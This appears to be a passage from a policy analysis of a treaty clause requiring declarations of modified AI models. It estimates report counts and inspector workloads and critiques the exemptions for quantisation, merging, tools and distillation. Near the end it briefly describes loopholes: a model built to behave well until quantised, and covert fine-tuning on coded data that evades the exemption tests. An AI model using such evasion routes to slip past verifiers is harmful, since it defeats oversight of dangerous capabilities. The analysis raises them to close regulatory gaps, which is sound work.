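The clause requires declarations in four cases, exempts three if they pass the tests, and does not cover case seven. The MIRI draft clearly requires a report in only one case. The European rule imposes no duties in any of the eight if the modifier knows how much compute was used to train the original model. If the company in case two can't find out or estimate that figure, the fallback limit of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP applies, and its run is three times that limit.

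The European Commission explains in its FAQ on the guidelines that it deliberately set the threshold high, so that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and most fine-tuning creates no duties. The rule is meant to divide legal responsibility between companies in a market, not to help an inspector find out which models exist. It also covers some models that nobody sells, because a model counts as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service or affect people's rights. Keeping its adapter in-house would therefore not exempt the hospital, and the adapter is outside the rule only because the training run is so small. The FAQ does not mention quantisation, merging, distillation or prompts, and the Commission adds that every case needs its own assessment.

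In the second case, the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues bans post-training runs "exceeding" 10²³ FLOP, so a run of exactly that size needs approval and a slightly larger one is illegal. The draft treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. A developer who planned a run at the limit but underestimated its compute by 5 per cent would start out under that presumption. A reporting clause doesn't need the presumption, because a late or inaccurate declaration is a breach whatever the developer intended.

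The sixth case depends on what counts as training compute. Training the small model takes 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the MIRI reporting threshold, but including the compute used to generate its training data brings the total to nearly twice the threshold. The draft's definition of FLOP covers "training and post-training" and does not mention generated data. The answer makes no difference under European practice, because both figures are below 10²³ FLOP, the Commission's usual threshold for a general-purpose model. The Commission describes that amount as typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large dataset.

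Two other provisions of the MIRI draft would not cover the twelve runs. One forbids rotating unmonitored chips among sites to defeat monitoring, but this developer could do all twelve runs on the same 16 chips. The other forbids using unmonitored chips for prohibited training, but no single run is prohibited. The total of 1.1 × 10²² FLOP would be reportable if it were done in one run.

The draft also lets its technical body create exceptions for activities such as medical technology, subject to a veto by the United States or China. The hospital doesn't need one at its current scale. If it did, the exception would depend on purpose, like the one for "prophylactic activities" in the biological protocol, but an outside body would grant this one.

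### How many reports to expect

Public repositories give a rough idea of how many declarations the clause would produce. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, the open model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, in a report that Constellation Research quotes and Fortune (2026) dates to 14 August. Developers added 180 to 210 a day during the first seven months of 2026. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), puts the total above 170,000 by the end of November, a figure roughly consistent with that rate. At 195 a day, Qwen alone accounts for about 71,000 new models a year.

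The August report also counts 82,506 derivatives of Google's models and puts Qwen's total at 2.6 times Meta's, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. If all three families grow in proportion to their size, together they produce about 140,000 derivatives a year.

This could be too low by half or more. Alibaba told Fortune that Qwen has over 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's count. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that fewer than 30 per cent of models on the platform have a listed parent, although some of the rest are originals with no parent. Private models are also missing from the count. But many of these derivatives come from base models so small that a verifier would not want the derivatives declared.

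To estimate how many of the 140,000 would need a declaration, we assume that half are fine-tuned models or adapters and half are quantised copies. The first figure has some support. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reproduces a Stanford chart in which uploads of fine-tuned models peaked at nearly 6,000 a month in April 2025, or nearly 72,000 a year.

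The remaining assumptions are guesses. Among fine-tuned models, 20 per cent fail the data condition, 5 per cent the tools condition and 10 per cent the tests, independently of one another. Among quantised copies, 3 per cent fail the tests and none fail anything else. Everyone keeps the required records, and so few runs reach 10²¹ FLOP that they don't affect the total. An inspector works 1,700 hours a year, spends ten minutes reading each report, and examines a random one in twenty for two working days each.

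| Version of the clause | Reports a year | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 24,000 | 14 |
| Without the data condition | 12,000 | 7 |
| Without the tools condition | 22,000 | 12 |
| Without the tests | 17,000 | 10 |
| No exemption at all | 140,000 | 80 |

The first row comes from 70,000 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9) + 70,000 × 0.03, or about 24,200. Even the last row is far below the earlier estimate of 300 readers, which covered several years of links across every model family on Hugging Face.

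Removing the data condition would halve the number of reports and the regime would need seven fewer inspectors. That reduction isn't worth it, because no other condition directly covers what the model was taught. A developer could then train a model on virus sequences and remain exempt as long as the model passed a test of its refusals. Removing the tools condition would reduce the workload very little, and the search-engine run in the third case would go unreported.

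The estimate is sensitive to the share of quantised copies. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* describes one IBM model with 18 direct descendants, of which 13 were quantised and five were fine-tuned. If the same share of all 140,000 models were quantised copies, the clause would produce about 15,000 reports.

The number of reports is even more sensitive to record-keeping. If 30 per cent of the developers who would otherwise be exempt kept no file, it would rise from 24,000 to about 59,000. That could easily happen, given how few models name a parent today. *Anatomy* also found that a derived model's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that some lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations. Many developers would therefore have to pass on a running compute total, and one careless developer could lose it for everyone after them.

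Software could solve much of this problem. About 30 per cent of the derived models in the same study had documentation with a phrase such as "automatically generated". The programs that write those pages could add the parent's hash and the compute total with no effort from the developer. Treaty parties would do well to persuade the makers of training software to add this feature before the clause takes effect.

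Popularity is also a poor basis for exempting models. Nobody knows within 14 days of a model's first run how popular it will be, and a person who modifies a model to build a weapon has no reason to upload it. A popularity condition could, however, cut the number of reports by more than half and still cover nearly all use. In the data behind *Economies of Open Intelligence*, the 45 per cent of models with at least 200 downloads accounted for 97.6 per cent of all downloads.

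### What the clause gets wrong

The definition fails most clearly in the seventh case. A developer who trains the model to use a search engine must declare the change, but one who connects a code interpreter to the unchanged model need not, even though this may add more capability. The harm duty in paragraph 5 applies only after somebody has demonstrated a problem. The regime could require companies that run declared models for the public to file a list of connected tools, perhaps once a year. This requirement would apply to many software companies that have never trained a model, but not to anyone who runs an open model privately. It seems worth imposing only on the original developers, who are few and already deal with the verifier.

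The merge in the fifth case is also wrongly exempt. Suppose one parent was declared because it had learned from laboratory protocols outside Annex A, and the other because it had learned to operate laboratory equipment. Averaging them requires no new data and only tools already on file. If the merged model passes the tests, the verifier never learns that someone has combined the two declared parents. Removing merges from the exemption would fix this. The added reporting should be modest, since *Anatomy* found merges to be considerably rarer than other kinds of derived model. It may increase, though, because the *Atlas* study reports that developers of language models have taken up merging and that merged models are often more popular than their parents.

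The clause is too strict for quantisation. It requires some 70,000 tests a year on copies whose makers have only rounded the weights, and about 2,100 of those copies would then need a declaration. The verifier could instead approve the common rounding methods by name after testing them on a range of models, but it would have to keep the list up to date. This would also create a loophole, because somebody could design a model that behaves well until a user rounds it with an approved method. Requiring the test only for the most widely used models would close part of this loophole with little extra testing.

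The clause is probably too strict about tools as well. Training a model to use a search engine is ordinary commercial work, and most reports of it would be of no interest. An annex could exempt harmless tools such as calendars, but not search engines or code interpreters, because they give access to so many other things. Since only about 2,500 reports a year are involved, the simplest choice is to accept them.

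The draft definition gives the right result for the sixth case, distillation, but for the wrong reason. The model must be declared because of its size, but whether a smaller one must be declared would depend on the word "distillation" in paragraph 3, which the clause doesn't define. Because the public web now contains a great deal of text written by language models, a literal reading could treat any new model trained on web pages as a distilled copy of every declared model whose output was in its training data. Defining distillation by the developer's purpose would bring back the problem of judging intentions. A token threshold would be better, for example one that covers only a model trained on more than 100 million tokens that its data records trace to a particular declared model. Developers would then have to keep track of where generated text came from, and a developer who bought it through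 an intermediary could claim not to know.

The definition can unintentionally cover the hospital's adapter, because the compute total includes training by earlier developers. If the hospital had started from somebody else's modified version with an undeclared 9.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP of training, its own small adapter would take the total past 10²¹. The minimum run size suggested earlier, 10²⁰ FLOP, would prevent this, but it would miss some compute when many developers each add a little.

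No reasonable revision of the definition would deal with a developer who designs a dangerous change to fit the exemption. Covert fine-tuning on coded data, as in the experiment by Halawi and colleagues, could meet all four conditions with as little compute as the hospital's adapter. Abolishing the exemption would add about 116,000 reports a year and require some 66 more inspectors, but the report on this model would look as harmless as the others. Spending some of that effort on random inspections of exempt developers' files would be more useful, though inspectors would still have to recognise the hidden code in the data. No wording of the clause would help if the developer never files anything and trains on hardware the verifier doesn't know about.
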